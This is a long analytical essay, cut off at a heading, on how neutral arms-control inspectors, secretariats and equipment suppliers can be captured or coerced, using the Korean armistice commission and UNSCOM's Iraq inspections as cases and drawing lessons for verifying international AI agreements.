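# How neutral inspectors, secretariats and manufacturers are captured or coerced, and what this means for verifying AI agreements

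## What neutral parties do in verification and how they can be turned

Verification means gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. UNIDIR and VERTIC's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from a United Nations research institute and a London research centre, lists its purposes as detecting violations, deterring them, and letting compliant states show openly and regularly that they comply. States can do this themselves, with satellites, spies and their own inspectors. Where they distrust each other, they often hand part of it to a neutral party. This is a person, firm, organisation or state that both sides trust to check the agreement, or to supply the means of checking it, because they think it favours neither.

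The best-known neutral party is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does similar work for chemical weapons. A panel of government experts that reported to the United Nations (2007) left the ultimate responsibility for judging compliance with the states that are party to a treaty. Neutral parties supply the facts on which governments base that judgement, and this alone gives a government reason to want influence over them.

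### Why rivals use a third party

The easiest check is to ask each state to report on itself. Nuclear verification begins with states declaring their nuclear material and where they keep it, and inspectors then compare the declarations with what they find. A declaration proves little about what a state has left out. The clearest example in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to its declared facilities. The IAEA learned of the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

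Sending one's own inspectors yields better evidence, at a cost to the state that admits them. The Soviet Union rejected inspections under the first agreements to limit strategic arms, SALT I, because it feared espionage. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put this dilemma into a model in which one state may arm in secret and its rival may answer with war or an arms race. A deal without inspections can hold only if

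δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt at secret arming succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the surplus the two sides create by avoiding both conflict and the cost of arming, G is what a newly armed cheat gains compared with being punished, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ is the weight each side gives to the next period. The formula compares what a cheat stands to lose, on the left, with what it stands to gain, on the right.

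If satellites and spies give only a low τ, the left side shrinks and the deal may fail. Admitting inspectors raises τ, but it also reveals bases, forces and weaknesses unrelated to the deal to the rival. Coe and Vaynman note that inspectors may even be spies who recruit sources, organise coups or pick targets for strikes. If the damage is severe enough, no degree of openness satisfies both parties.

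A neutral inspectorate is meant to achieve the higher τ without the espionage. It also addresses the worry that a rival's inspectors could invent a violation when their government wants a pretext. In *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations*, Abbott and Snidal (1998) identify centralisation and independence as the key properties of such organisations. Verification draws on both, because members share one set of experts and instruments that no single member commands. States without their own satellites also get data they could not otherwise collect.

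The solution is imperfect even when everyone is honest. Inspectors on a military base or in a chemical plant will see things unrelated to the treaty, so some treaties let the host cover equipment with shrouds or switch off computers during a visit. The model also assumes that both players know τ. If one side has secretly turned the inspectorate, the other is relying on a detection rate that no longer holds, and may have relaxed its own intelligence effort as a result.

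### Four roles

Neutral parties do different jobs, and each job gives its holder something different to falsify or withhold.

| Neutral party | Its work | What it could falsify or withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | Visits sites, takes measurements and samples, reports what it finds | Record a false reading, skip a room, or pass what it saw to a government |
| Secretariat | Runs the organisation and carries findings to the member states | Soften, delay or shelve a true finding |
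| Equipment manufacturer | Builds the sensors, seals, cipher machines or chips on which the check depends | Build in a hidden weakness, or stop deliveries and repairs |
| Host of a shared facility | Provides the land, power and guards for a place that both sides use | Let one side in secretly, or shut the other out |

One organisation may combine several of these roles. Under Article XII of the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, an inspector who finds a violation reports it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of member states. The Board calls on the offending state to remedy the violation and informs the other members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. Even a correct finding therefore has no effect until both the Director General and the Board act on it.

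### The promise of independence

The standard protection for international staff rests on promises by both the staff and member states. Under Article 100 of the United Nations Charter, the Secretary-General and the staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority. Member states undertake to respect the international character of the staff's work and not to try to influence them. The United Nations' own commentary on the Charter treats the staff's obligation as a continuing duty that every employee takes on personally. UN Today's *The UN must be impartial to the parties* recounts that staff swear an oath to act with only the organisation's interests in view.

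Article VII of the IAEA Statute, which opened for signature in October 1956, repeats both halves in nearly the same words. It also prohibits staff from disclosing industrial secrets or other confidential information, and it counts the agency's guards as staff.

Both clauses forbid instructions, but an official can depend on a government without receiving any. They do not specify who nominates, pays, admits and dismisses the staff, and neighbouring clauses give governments a large say in those decisions. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a candidate. The IAEA's Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the approval of the General Conference of all members, and the Director General works under the Board's control. The Board also sets the rules on hiring, pay and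 dismissal. The Statute puts competence and integrity first in recruitment, but it also requires "due regard" for what each member contributes to the agency, which gives a large contributor an argument for more posts.

Neither clause rules out secondment, in which a government lends an employee to the organisation and usually goes on paying the salary. The Statute has the agency designate its inspectors "after consultation with" the state they will visit, and some treaties let a state refuse individuals. Governments also control enforcement. A member that persistently violates the Statute can lose its privileges only if the Board recommends it and two-thirds of the members voting agree.

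There is a good case for this arrangement. Governments pay for the agency and bear the risk if it errs, and a Board that can discipline a Director General can act against one who has taken a bribe. Any state would find it hard to trust an inspectorate that answered to nobody. But governments can use the same powers to hold the agency accountable or to pressure it, and an outsider can't tell from the treaty's text which they are doing.

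### The routes of influence

A neutral party can be captured or coerced. A captured party comes to serve one side's interest through bribery, ownership, staff selection or dependence. A coerced party changes what it does because someone threatens its access, money, people, trade or office.

Governments can weaken an inspectorate before any inspection begins by influencing who is selected. A government can nominate loyal candidates or lend staff whose careers will continue at home. An inspected state can reject inspectors it finds too able; UNIDIR and VERTIC note that some treaties let parties strike individuals or whole nationalities from the list. The inspectorate then loses the person who would have known which question to ask, without anyone having to falsify anything, and outsiders see only an ordinary personnel decision.

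Governments can influence findings by pressuring the head of a secretariat, because findings pass through that one office and its holder needs governments' votes to get and keep the job. They can also apply pressure through the budget. An IAEA member loses its vote only when its arrears reach the equivalent of two years' contributions, and even then the Conference may let it keep its vote if the failure to pay was beyond its control. A large contributor can therefore withhold a great deal of money before losing its vote.

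Bribery works on a smaller scale, corrupting one inspector to influence a particular reading or shipment. It is cheap and secret, but a second inspector who repeats the measurement may expose it. Owning or infiltrating an equipment supplier takes far longer and costs far more, but a weakness in the design goes into every device the firm sells. Honest inspectors using such a device would unknowingly report its errors, and repeating the measurement with the same model would not help.

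A firm or a shared facility is also based in a country with its own trade, alliances and security to protect. A government that cannot bribe the manufacturer may be able to threaten the state that licenses its exports. The manufacturer then obeys its own country's law, and no one inside it has betrayed anybody. Unlike secret ownership, this pressure is usually visible, so the other side at least knows that it must discount the party's neutrality.

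### False clearance, false accusation and the report that nobody makes

A turned inspectorate can falsely clear a party that is breaking the rules or falsely accuse one that is complying. False clearance serves the inspected state. UNIDIR and VERTIC warn of the rare violator that submits to verification precisely to claim a "clean bill of health". False accusation serves a rival that wants sanctions, a pretext for force or a way out of the agreement. Formal work on arms control can leave out false accusation. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring sometimes overlooks arming but never reports arming that did not happen.

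Neither kind of error proves bad faith. Inspectors missed Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, but their safeguards were designed to check declared facilities, so even an entirely honest agency would have missed it.

Blocked reporting is a separate outcome, in which a state keeps inspectors from reaching a finding. According to the United Nations panel, inspectors can detect a violation only if they identify the right place, reach it before the evidence is gone, and have enough access to take samples, question people and read documents. If a state refuses, they cannot honestly report a finding. Baker reports that the IAEA has a settled practice of not declaring a state that has accepted only the basic safeguards agreement free of secret facilities, because the agency lacks the means to know. Even among the 132 states that had also accepted wider inspection powers, 60 of the agency's evaluations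 for 2021 were still open.

When a refusal leaves inspectors with nothing to report, governments are tempted to interpret the missing report however suits them. But a refusal may be lawful, and its motive may not be to hide a violation. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to use what they revealed to help overthrow the regime, rather than because it had weapons to hide. A missing report is still a loss to everyone who relied on it, but it should be counted separately from a false one.

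### When the accusation of bias is itself a tactic

A state that has received a damaging report can dispute the finding or attack the inspectors who made it. Attacking the inspectors is often easier because it requires no technical evidence. It also shifts the argument from the state's conduct to the inspectors' nationality or funding, and gives the state a reason to refuse the next visit. The inspectorate's duty of confidentiality may prevent it from publishing the evidence that would clear it.

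The most effective accusations start from something true. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes an example from the debates over a nuclear test ban. A state really could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but how well this would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. A state can similarly use the fact that an inspector once worked for a rival government to support a complaint of bias. That fact deserves an answer, but it does not show that the inspector misreported anything.

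An honest inspectorate that has caught a violator and a captured one that is framing an innocent state would publish much the same report, so telling them apart takes other evidence. The most direct is evidence of how someone influenced the inspectorate, such as a payment, a hidden owner, an instruction, or a draft that changed after a call from a government. Next is replication. If a laboratory with no tie to the inspectorate gets the same result from its own half of a sample, the result no longer depends on trusting the first laboratory, although both could still be wrong if someone tampered with the sample before they received it. The direction of past errors is also informative when there are enough of them, since honest mistakes should not consistently favour one government.

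A state's accusation against an inspector is more credible if the state objected before the visit and offers to admit a replacement of equal skill than if it accepted the same inspector's favourable reports for years and complained only after an unfavourable one. This is weak evidence, because a state may discover infiltration late. An inspectorate can also contain spies even when the state accusing it is cheating.

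### Why AI agreements raise the question

Agreements on advanced AI would badly need neutral parties, but few would be available. The work to be checked is secret, and Daley points out that a single cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so an inspector who measures one use may learn about the others. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a trusted third party that shares only its conclusions as ideal, but considers it "extremely difficult" to find or create one that all the major powers would accept. It proposes putting the checking into tamper-proof hardware attached to the chips, which shifts much of the trust from inspectors to whoever designs and makes that hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* also sees advantages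 in hardware when no auditor is trusted by everyone, but it calls for several states to examine the components for hidden backdoors. It estimates that a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

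## Korea, 1953–1957: a neutral commission whose members were chosen by the two sides

Enemies who cannot agree on a neutral inspectorate can each choose half of its members, as they did under the armistice that halted the Korean War on 27 July 1953. One side was the United Nations Command, the American-led force that had fought for South Korea, and the other was the North Korean army and the Chinese "People's Volunteers". Each side expected the other to use the truce to rearm.

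*The Korean War Armistice Agreement* (1953) froze both armies at their existing strength. Paragraph 13(c) banned reinforcements, though each side could rotate up to 35,000 troops a month, man for man. Paragraph 13(d) banned additional combat aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons and ammunition, but let each side replace what it had lost or worn out, piece for piece, with the same type. All this traffic had to pass through ten named ports of entry, five in the North and five in the South, and each side had to report it. The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was to check those reports at the ports. It could also investigate elsewhere in Korea, outside the demilitarised zone between the armies, if either side alleged a violation.

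The United Nations Command had first asked for unrestricted mutual inspection. As Zala, Steiner and Bär recount in *Die Schweiz und die NNSC* (2023), an edition of Swiss diplomatic documents, the northern side refused and in December 1951 proposed neutral inspectors who would stay at the ports of entry. The Command nominated Sweden, Norway and Switzerland, and the northern side nominated Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union. The Command would not accept the Soviet Union as a neutral, and in May 1952 the negotiators agreed on two states each, dropping the Soviet Union and Norway.

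The armistice defined neutral nations as "those nations whose combatant forces have not participated in the hostilities in Korea". Poland and Czechoslovakia met this test although both were Soviet allies. The Swiss foreign minister, Max Petitpierre, warned his cabinet in August 1952 that Switzerland would be the neutral of a belligerent. Before accepting, Switzerland told Washington that it would act for both parties and not as the agent of the side that had nominated it.

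### An even number at every level

The commission had four members, one senior officer from each state. It oversaw twenty inspection teams, ten at the ports and ten mobile and in reserve. Each team had at least four officers, half from each pair of states, and even a sub-team of two had one officer from each pair. The armistice gave nobody a casting vote. The commission reported its findings to the Military Armistice Commission, where five officers from each side sat without a chairman and could settle violations only by negotiation.

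Because of two other clauses, two members could hold up a finding without refuting it. One clause required a team to report as a whole, and a report from an individual member counted as "information only". The other barred the Military Armistice Commission from taking final action on a team's report until the neutral commission had evaluated it.

The teams also depended on the inspected side for practical help, because each commander supplied drivers, interpreters and communications in his own territory. Jonsson's *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (2006), a history based largely on accounts by Swedish and Swiss members, notes that Poland and Czechoslovakia each sent 300 men to run their own supplies and communications. Switzerland sent 96 and Sweden 75, and they relied on the belligerents for these.

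### Apples, scrap metal and an airfield

Inspectors in the North saw what the North announced. At Manpo, on the Chinese border, they checked about four trains a week after giving two hours' notice. They could not examine original documents, and their results always matched the North Korean figures exactly. At Sinanju there was no traffic to check. In November 1953 Sven Grafström, the head of the Swedish delegation, toured the two railway stations in Sinuiju with a party of about thirty. He found boxes of apples at one and scrap at the other.

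An inspector would see empty platforms whether North Korea was importing no weapons, as it maintained, or bringing them in elsewhere, as the United Nations Command believed. Grafström thought effective control would take about a hundred inspection sites on both sides.

The mobile teams existed to settle such questions, and the Command asked for one on 12 October 1953, citing intelligence that North Korea had shipped in jet fighters in containers after the armistice and taken them to the airfield at Uiju. According to Jonsson, the Polish and Czechoslovak members asked how such a transport was possible, argued that a side could refuse a team, and then complained of a formal error in the request. When the team went, it inspected the airfield but not its surroundings and found no containers. The Swiss member asked for the aviation journal to learn whether the fighters there dated from the war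 or had come later, but the base commander refused. The Czechoslovak members then proposed a joint report saying that the aircraft had been there during the war. Sweden and Switzerland would not agree, and the commission reported nothing.

Tomáš Smetánka found records in Czech archives of some fifty secret meetings between the commission's Czechoslovak and Polish members and their Chinese and North Korean allies. In the conference proceedings *Korean Security and the 65 Year Search for Peace*, he estimates that about a hundred took place in the commission's first year. Typically a Chinese officer explained the situation and told the two delegations what line to take in the next day's session. On the day of the Uiju request, the officer said "We need to gain time" and planned to dispute whether a team should be sent at all. A week later a Czechoslovak delegate complained that his allies had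 wasted the delay. He said they had had more than 46 hours to empty the place and leave only the bombed-out planes.

This direct evidence of capture comes from the accused's own files. It does not establish when the fighters arrived, but a delegate who regretted that nobody had emptied the airfield presumably thought it held something to hide. The participants knew how damaging the meetings were. After a Czechoslovak officer who had attended them attempted suicide and was treated by Americans, the Chinese delegation feared he would talk and recommended moving him "even if he should not survive".

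The northern side had chosen governments that already shared its aims, so nobody had to bribe or threaten the two delegations. It also had reasons other than cheating to limit inspection. In February 1954 the Chinese and North Koreans told their partners that imported factories were tied to national defence, and that the enemy must not learn how fast the North was building. The same fear is central to Coe and Vaynman's model.

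### What each side said about the inspectors

The heads of the Czechoslovak and Polish delegations publicly rejected the charge that control in the North was inadequate, according to summaries of the commission's papers by Dodis, the Swiss research centre for diplomatic documents. They also accused the United Nations Command of violating the armistice. The Swiss and Swedish delegations called these accusations a distortion in a letter that Dodis summarises. In May 1954 the Polish delegate refused to sign a document that the Swiss and Swedish generals had prepared.

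American officials also accused both delegations of spying in the South. A Czechoslovak directive of 1974 gave the delegation an intelligence function, and *Korean Security and the 65 Year Search for Peace* describes regular reports to Prague on South Korea's military and economy. This is good evidence of spying in the later decades but only suggestive for the 1950s.

Swiss and Swedish members had more to inspect in the South, where the Command reported large troop rotations and replacements of weapons. But Grafström found the Command careless with its paperwork, and from April 1954 the Command imposed restrictions like those in the North. Inspectors no longer saw original documents and had to apply before they could check rotations. In his final report, the *Schlussbericht des Chefs der schweizerischen NNSC-Delegation, Minister Real*, Fritz Real, who led the Swiss delegation in 1956, wrote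 that the Command had turned much of the port work over to South Korean services and kept inspectors at a distance to avoid clashes with South Koreans. It had also offered helicopter flights in place of checks on the ground. Real thought these limits were hardly compatible with the armistice.

Sources disagree about inspections in the North in this period. Zala and colleagues write that North Korea had allowed no investigations at its ports since February 1954. Real writes that in 1956 Polish and Czechoslovak inspectors there insisted on visiting every announced shipment, and he suspects they wanted to make control in the North look more effective. He was directing Swiss inspectors then, so his account is probably the better guide to that year. Either way, the inspections involved little or no surprise.

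A Czech author has argued that the Swiss and Swedes defended the United Nations Command much as the Poles and Czechoslovaks defended the North. Smetánka rejects this on the basis of Czech files, but those files could hardly show what passed between Bern, Stockholm and Washington. According to Swiss documents, the Poles and Czechoslovaks always voted together, so the decision went the North's way if Switzerland abstained. Switzerland therefore felt obliged to join Sweden in voting against them, and came to look like one side's advocate.

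### Washington wants the commission gone

By 1954 the United States believed the commission did more harm than good, because it restrained the side that reported its traffic and did little about the side that did not. That year the Joint Chiefs of Staff recognised, in a document published by the U.S. Department of State, that political considerations might rule out dissolving it unilaterally unless Sweden and Switzerland left first. American diplomats therefore pressed those two governments, "vigorously" according to the U.S. Department of State's 1956 *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Korea*. The telegram added that both governments felt unable to act if they appeared to be under duress.

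South Korea used cruder methods. Around New Year 1955, its chief of police encouraged Polish and Czechoslovak members to leave "peacefully", saying he could not guarantee their safety. Demonstrators later targeted the commission.

The northern side wanted the commission to survive. After Switzerland and Sweden announced in April 1954 that they would have to reconsider their participation, the instruction at the next secret meeting was to "make no obstacles to inspections". In August the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told the generals to do all they could to keep the commission, so that the Americans would be blamed if it ended.

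Diplomatic coercion failed in its main aim, as Sweden and Switzerland refused to leave the commission. Both wanted to be rid of the task, and they proposed withdrawing the teams from the ports, which a Swedish diplomat in Beijing discussed with the Chinese government in early 1956. But the Swiss judged that leaving at American urging would destroy their claim to independence.

On 31 May 1956 the Command's representative, General Robert Gard, announced that it was unilaterally suspending the inspection provisions in the South. He blamed northern violations and Polish and Czechoslovak obstruction. He also insisted that the Command had cooperated fully, but Real's account contradicts this. Gard pointed out that the North had filed 162 reports on combat material, none of them mentioning aircraft, against 1,969 from the Command. The North would also have filed fewer reports if it had imported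 less, so the figures prove little by themselves, and the commission was supposed to find out whether the North had imported less or failed to report.

On 5 June the commission unanimously accepted a Swiss proposal to withdraw its teams provisionally, hoping that the two sides would settle the matter between them, but they did not. On the evening of 8 June a letter arrived from Gard saying that the suspension would take effect the next day. The commission met after midnight and recalled its remaining teams from three ports in the North and three in the South. Jonsson considers the suspension a breach of paragraph 61, which required both sides to agree to any amendment. Real noted that most of the Command's evidence against the Polish and Czechoslovak members dated from before the autumn of 1955. He attributed the timing of the suspension partly to South Korean pressure and partly to American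 impatience with Swiss and Swedish diplomacy.

The limit on weapons lasted another year. On 21 June 1957 the Command suspended paragraph 13(d) until the military balance was restored and the North showed that it meant to observe the armistice. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had already announced that the United States would bring atomic warheads to South Korea. American officials had believed for years that the North was rearming, but Jonsson describes how they struggled to prove it well enough to justify dropping the limit. Inspectors able to report on the North might have given them that proof, or shown that they were wrong.

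### When the chosen neutrals change sides

The commission stayed on in Panmunjom, where it processed troop reports and sometimes carried messages between the two sides. Its composition became a problem again when communist rule ended in Czechoslovakia and Poland and both countries drew closer to South Korea. In 1992 North Korea called on both to stop sending new heads of delegation, and they refused. When Czechoslovakia split in 1993, North Korea would not accept the Czech Republic as its successor on the commission, and the Czech delegation left in April. North Korea forced out the Polish delegation in early 1995.

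North Korea had treated Poland and Czechoslovakia as neutral as long as they were its allies. The armistice lets the commission act only when equal numbers of members from each pair are present, so these departures left it without a quorum. Sweden and Switzerland kept meeting anyway. Poland never gave up its seat, and a 2021 Swiss government statement still lists it as a member.

### Khrushchev's three officials and Hammarskjöld's reply

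In September 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed a similar structure for the leadership of the United Nations. He wanted to replace the Secretary-General with three officials, one from the West, one from the socialist states and one from the countries outside both blocs. He accused the Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, of serving Western interests in the Congo, where the UN had sent troops. The following spring he told the American columnist Walter Lippmann that there were neutral countries but no neutral men. If he was right, a single official will always favour someone, and it is safer to have open partisans who can check each other than one whose bias is hidden.

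Hammarskjöld answered at Oxford on 30 May 1961, in *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*. He conceded that officials have sympathies and convictions, but argued that they must be aware of them and keep them from influencing their work, as a judge must. In his view, an official remains neutral even when following the law and the facts leads to conflict with a government. He relied on the Charter's ban on taking instructions from governments, and warned that states might well lose peace if they abandoned the principle.

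Korea partly supports Khrushchev's case, because the northern side's neutrals were partisans. Hammarskjöld's standard did not apply to them, or to the Swiss and Swedes, since all were officers whom governments had appointed and could instruct. Yet Real, who came from a state the Command had nominated, plainly recorded the Command's own breaches, which is hard to reconcile with Khrushchev's maxim.

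The record is much worse for Khrushchev's remedy, because the commission's even split blocked findings whether or not they had merit. At Uiju it stopped an unsupported clearance, because Sweden and Switzerland could withhold their agreement. In 1957 it stopped a well-supported accusation. The Polish and Czechoslovak members wanted to condemn the Command's openly announced suspension of paragraph 13(d). The Swiss and Swedes replied that the matter lay outside the commission's mandate and that it could not act without unity. The commission issued no judgement in either case.

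Balanced membership did not keep out every doubtful statement either. Much of the data came from the two sides, and the inspectors had few means of testing it. Members could agree on the figures because nobody had been able to contradict them. The Swiss delegation head signed monthly evaluations of the traffic until the inspections ended, and Real was relieved to be rid of the responsibility for compliance that signing them implied.

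A deadlock of this kind favours whichever side has more to hide, because the lack of findings can be used to dismiss charges against it. According to a United Nations record, a delegate in a General Assembly committee dismissed the charge of a northern build-up because no evidence from the neutral commission supported it. He was right that there was no such evidence, but the commission had never had the access to collect it.

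Khrushchev's plan differed from the Korean commission in having a third member from outside the blocs. The four states on that commission also sat on a separate one for prisoners of war who refused repatriation, which India chaired and where a fifth vote could break a tie. Khrushchev's third official could also have broken ties if two votes were enough, but if all three had to agree, he would only have added another veto. An official whose vote decides between two fixed blocs also needs the personal impartiality that Khrushchev said no one had.

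## Iraq, 1991–1999: inspectors on loan from governments and the use of inspections for espionage

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, UN Security Council resolution 687 created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). A single Executive Chairman led it and answered to the Council, which avoided the even split that had paralysed the Korean commission. The first chairman was Rolf Ekéus, a diplomat from Sweden, which had not fought in the war. UNSCOM was to find Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and make sure they were eliminated. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. An embargo on Iraqi oil would end once the Council was satisfied that Iraq had disarmed.

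Ekéus expected a short technical job, since Iraq could earn at least 15 billion dollars a year from oil by cooperating. But Iraq declared only some of its missiles and chemical weapons, and denied having any biological or nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors who had come to check Iraq's declarations now had to find what was missing from them. They needed intelligence to do this, but UNSCOM had no satellites, spy planes or codebreakers of its own.

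### Borrowed experts, aircraft and intelligence

UNSCOM kept a small core of staff in New York and assembled a new team for each inspection. In Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (1998), an interview recorded the year after he left UNSCOM, Ekéus said he put expertise ahead of geographical spread. He had little choice, because six or seven countries supplied almost all the biologists and only the five recognised nuclear powers had people who knew how to build a nuclear weapon. China declined to lend missile experts. Ekéus thought this was because specialists who work together every day eventually tell each other how things are done at home.

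Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer, joined UNSCOM in September 1991. He said in Yale-UN Oral History's *Scott Ritter* (1998) that Americans and Britons got most of the important positions and that UNSCOM shared out the lesser ones among other countries. He defended this by saying that the American and British governments had the best people and were willing to lend them.

Voluntary contributions and frozen Iraqi assets funded UNSCOM. Ekéus explained that the Council had kept it off the regular UN budget so that the General Assembly could not interfere in its appointments. This protected UNSCOM from pressure by the Assembly but made it depend on donors until Iraqi oil revenue began to cover its costs.

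The United States also lent a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft and paid for its flights. UNSCOM chose the targets, but the film went first to Washington, where American analysts interpreted it. In Bahrain, where the teams gathered before entering Iraq, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia ran an office called Gateway. Its staff gave inspectors secret briefings before a mission and helped to debrief them afterwards, and the four governments learned what the inspectors had seen. At first the Americans showed satellite images only to other Americans, but they relented after UNSCOM's staff threatened to stop using Gateway. Information therefore passed from the inspectors to a few governments, with UNSCOM's agreement, years before anyone intercepted a radio message.

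UNSCOM relied on a promise much like Article 100 of the Charter to prevent misuse of this channel. Each expert signed a contract with Ekéus, promising to report only to him and to take no instructions from a government. In a later interview, Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (2000), he said he thought most of them had kept that promise. But he also worried that warnings were reaching Iraq, and he limited knowledge of the next target to himself, the mission planner and the operations officer. Ritter maintained that Russian, French and Chinese inspectors reported to their governments, which passed the information to Baghdad. He produced no documents to support this, and some UN officials instead suspected Iraqis assigned to the United Nations.

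Ritter's employment shows how secondment worked. The United Nations paid him until early 1994, but from July 1995 the US Department of Defense paid him, because new UN staffing rules were an obstacle to rehiring him. UNSCOM had to ask Washington to extend the arrangement every six months. Ritter still fought for UNSCOM's control of its own inspections and eventually accused Washington in public, so the Pentagon's salary did not make him its agent in any simple sense. But Washington could have removed one of UNSCOM's most important inspectors by declining to renew his contract.

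### From hidden trucks to intercepted radio

In June 1991 Iraqi guards stopped a team of inspectors at the gate of a military site. Two of them climbed a water tower and saw trucks leaving by the back, and when the team gave chase, soldiers opened fire. The trucks carried calutrons, machines for enriching uranium. In later years, according to Ekéus, convoys of trucks kept moving what Iraq wanted to hide, and Iraqi observers radioed ahead to say where the inspectors were heading. UNSCOM needed to know who was giving the drivers their orders, because better maps of buildings were of little use against these methods.

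In August 1995, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected to Jordan. He told the CIA that the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization ran the effort to conceal Iraq's weapons, according to TIME's *Bugging Saddam* (1999). The same two bodies guarded Saddam and his palaces, so anyone who listened to them to find weapons would also learn how he was protected.

Ritter asked Israel for commercial radio scanners and recorders, and Ekéus approved their use in 1996, according to a Washington Post article of 8 January 1999 by Thomas Lippman and Barton Gellman, which Klevnas reproduced in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*. Inspectors carried the equipment into Iraq, worked out which frequencies the security units used and recorded their messages. Some were warnings to weapons facilities that an inspection team was on its way. UNSCOM could not decode the messages,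 so it sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States. The translations came back too late to catch a convoy, but they showed the inspectors how the concealment worked.

Ekéus and Ritter both insisted that UNSCOM controlled the operation at this stage. Ritter told Lynch (1999), in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, that his team would "dump" anything it learned about Saddam's personal safety. But analysts in three countries also had the recordings, so the team could vouch only for its own files. In early 1997, a year before the arrangement changed, Ekéus told members of the Security Council that the search for weapons might produce information useful for tracking Saddam.

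The United States took over in March 1998, when agents of the Defense Intelligence Agency entered Baghdad as members of an UNSCOM team and installed automatic monitors hidden in everyday objects. The monitors tracked the frequencies of interest to the National Security Agency (NSA) and relayed the signals by satellite to its headquarters at Fort Meade, where analysts decoded and translated them.

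American officials told Lippman and Gellman that the change was meant to protect inspectors, who were in danger if Iraqi guards found a scanner on them. TIME adds that British analysts had tired of thousands of hours of conversation, 99 per cent of it useless. Ritter said Washington had pressed Britain and Israel to withdraw so that it alone would have the material. He is the only source for this motive, but American officials confirmed the result he described. Israel had given UNSCOM complete transcripts, whereas the NSA sent partial ones, and only to UNSCOM's new chairman, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer. Ritter also told The Village Voice (*A Most Unusual Collection Agency*) that only international staff with American security clearances could take part.

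### What Washington kept

Ritter resigned in August 1998, complaining that the United States was giving UNSCOM too little intelligence. In January 1999 the press disclosed that the United States had kept some of the intelligence gathered through UNSCOM for itself. US officials had denied using such material for American purposes, but on 7 January they acknowledged that Washington had passed on what was relevant to the weapons search and kept the rest, including information that might help to destabilise Saddam's government.

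They defended this by arguing that UN resolutions called on member states to help UNSCOM, and that UNSCOM had asked for the intercepts. They also said that Iraq had given the job of hiding weapons to the president's bodyguards, and that the retained material had been of little use. One senior official asked TIME, "Are we supposed to put our fingers in our ears?" A White House aide told the magazine that UNSCOM's whole purpose had been to spy on Iraq.

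This argument has some merit, because resolution 687 gave Iraq no right to keep weapons secrets from the Council. But the resolution gave no single member a right to Iraq's other secrets, and UNSCOM could not test the officials' assurance that they had passed on everything relevant, because it saw only what they sent. Its staff grew suspicious enough that Washington let some of them examine raw material at Fort Meade. Ritter said UNSCOM had received no briefing from the new system by the time he left. American officials replied that they had cut off Ritter, not UNSCOM, citing his marriage to a Russian and an investigation into whether he had improperly given secrets to Israel. Both statements may be true, since Ritter would not have seen what reached Butler and Duelfer.

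Butler rejected the charges as "utterly without foundation" and denied having handed any function of UNSCOM to the Americans. He said he had accepted help from member states, as the resolutions allowed, and had not used it to help the United States. His denial is hard to reconcile with the officials' description of a system that the NSA installed, controlled and decoded, though he may have regarded the system as another form of assistance, like the U-2. He attacked Ritter's reliability in Yale-UN Oral History's *Ambassador Richard Butler* (2001), saying that Ritter had invented a White House meeting at which Butler supposedly fitted inspections to an American bombing timetable. That weakens claims that rest on Ritter alone, but it does not affect what American officials admitted.

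Ekéus replied that in his time the listening had been a multinational effort led by a country other than the United States. He said that if someone had later organised an undercover operation inside UNSCOM, it was "stupid beyond belief", because it allowed Russia and others to attack the commission.

The intercepts may also have helped to choose bombing targets, but this is less certain. American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998, hitting the headquarters of the Special Security Organization and the home of the man who ran the concealment and Saddam's security. Lynch found it unclear whether material gathered through UNSCOM had guided the strikes. American officials conceded that the devices had recorded details of possible targets, but the United States had many other sources on Iraq, so the choice of buildings is not enough to establish where the information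 came from.

A second disclosure came on 2 March 1999 in the Washington Post. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarises the Post's report that American technicians, without UNSCOM's knowledge, had hidden antennas in equipment they installed in 1996 to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office. According to the report, the antennas picked up microwave traffic between Iraqi commanders and their units that was unrelated to banned weapons. Butler, Ekéus and the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, all denied knowing of such an operation. A White House spokesman, quoted in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, said everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had been told.

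The evidence for the antennas is weaker than for the radio intercepts, because it comes from unnamed officials and documents that the government did not confirm. If the report is right, the antennas were a more serious abuse. UNSCOM had wanted the intercepts for its own work and lost control of them, but it had never asked for the antennas. Inspectors could not have affected the antennas even by following the contract with Ekéus exactly.

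### Iraq's demand that the Americans leave

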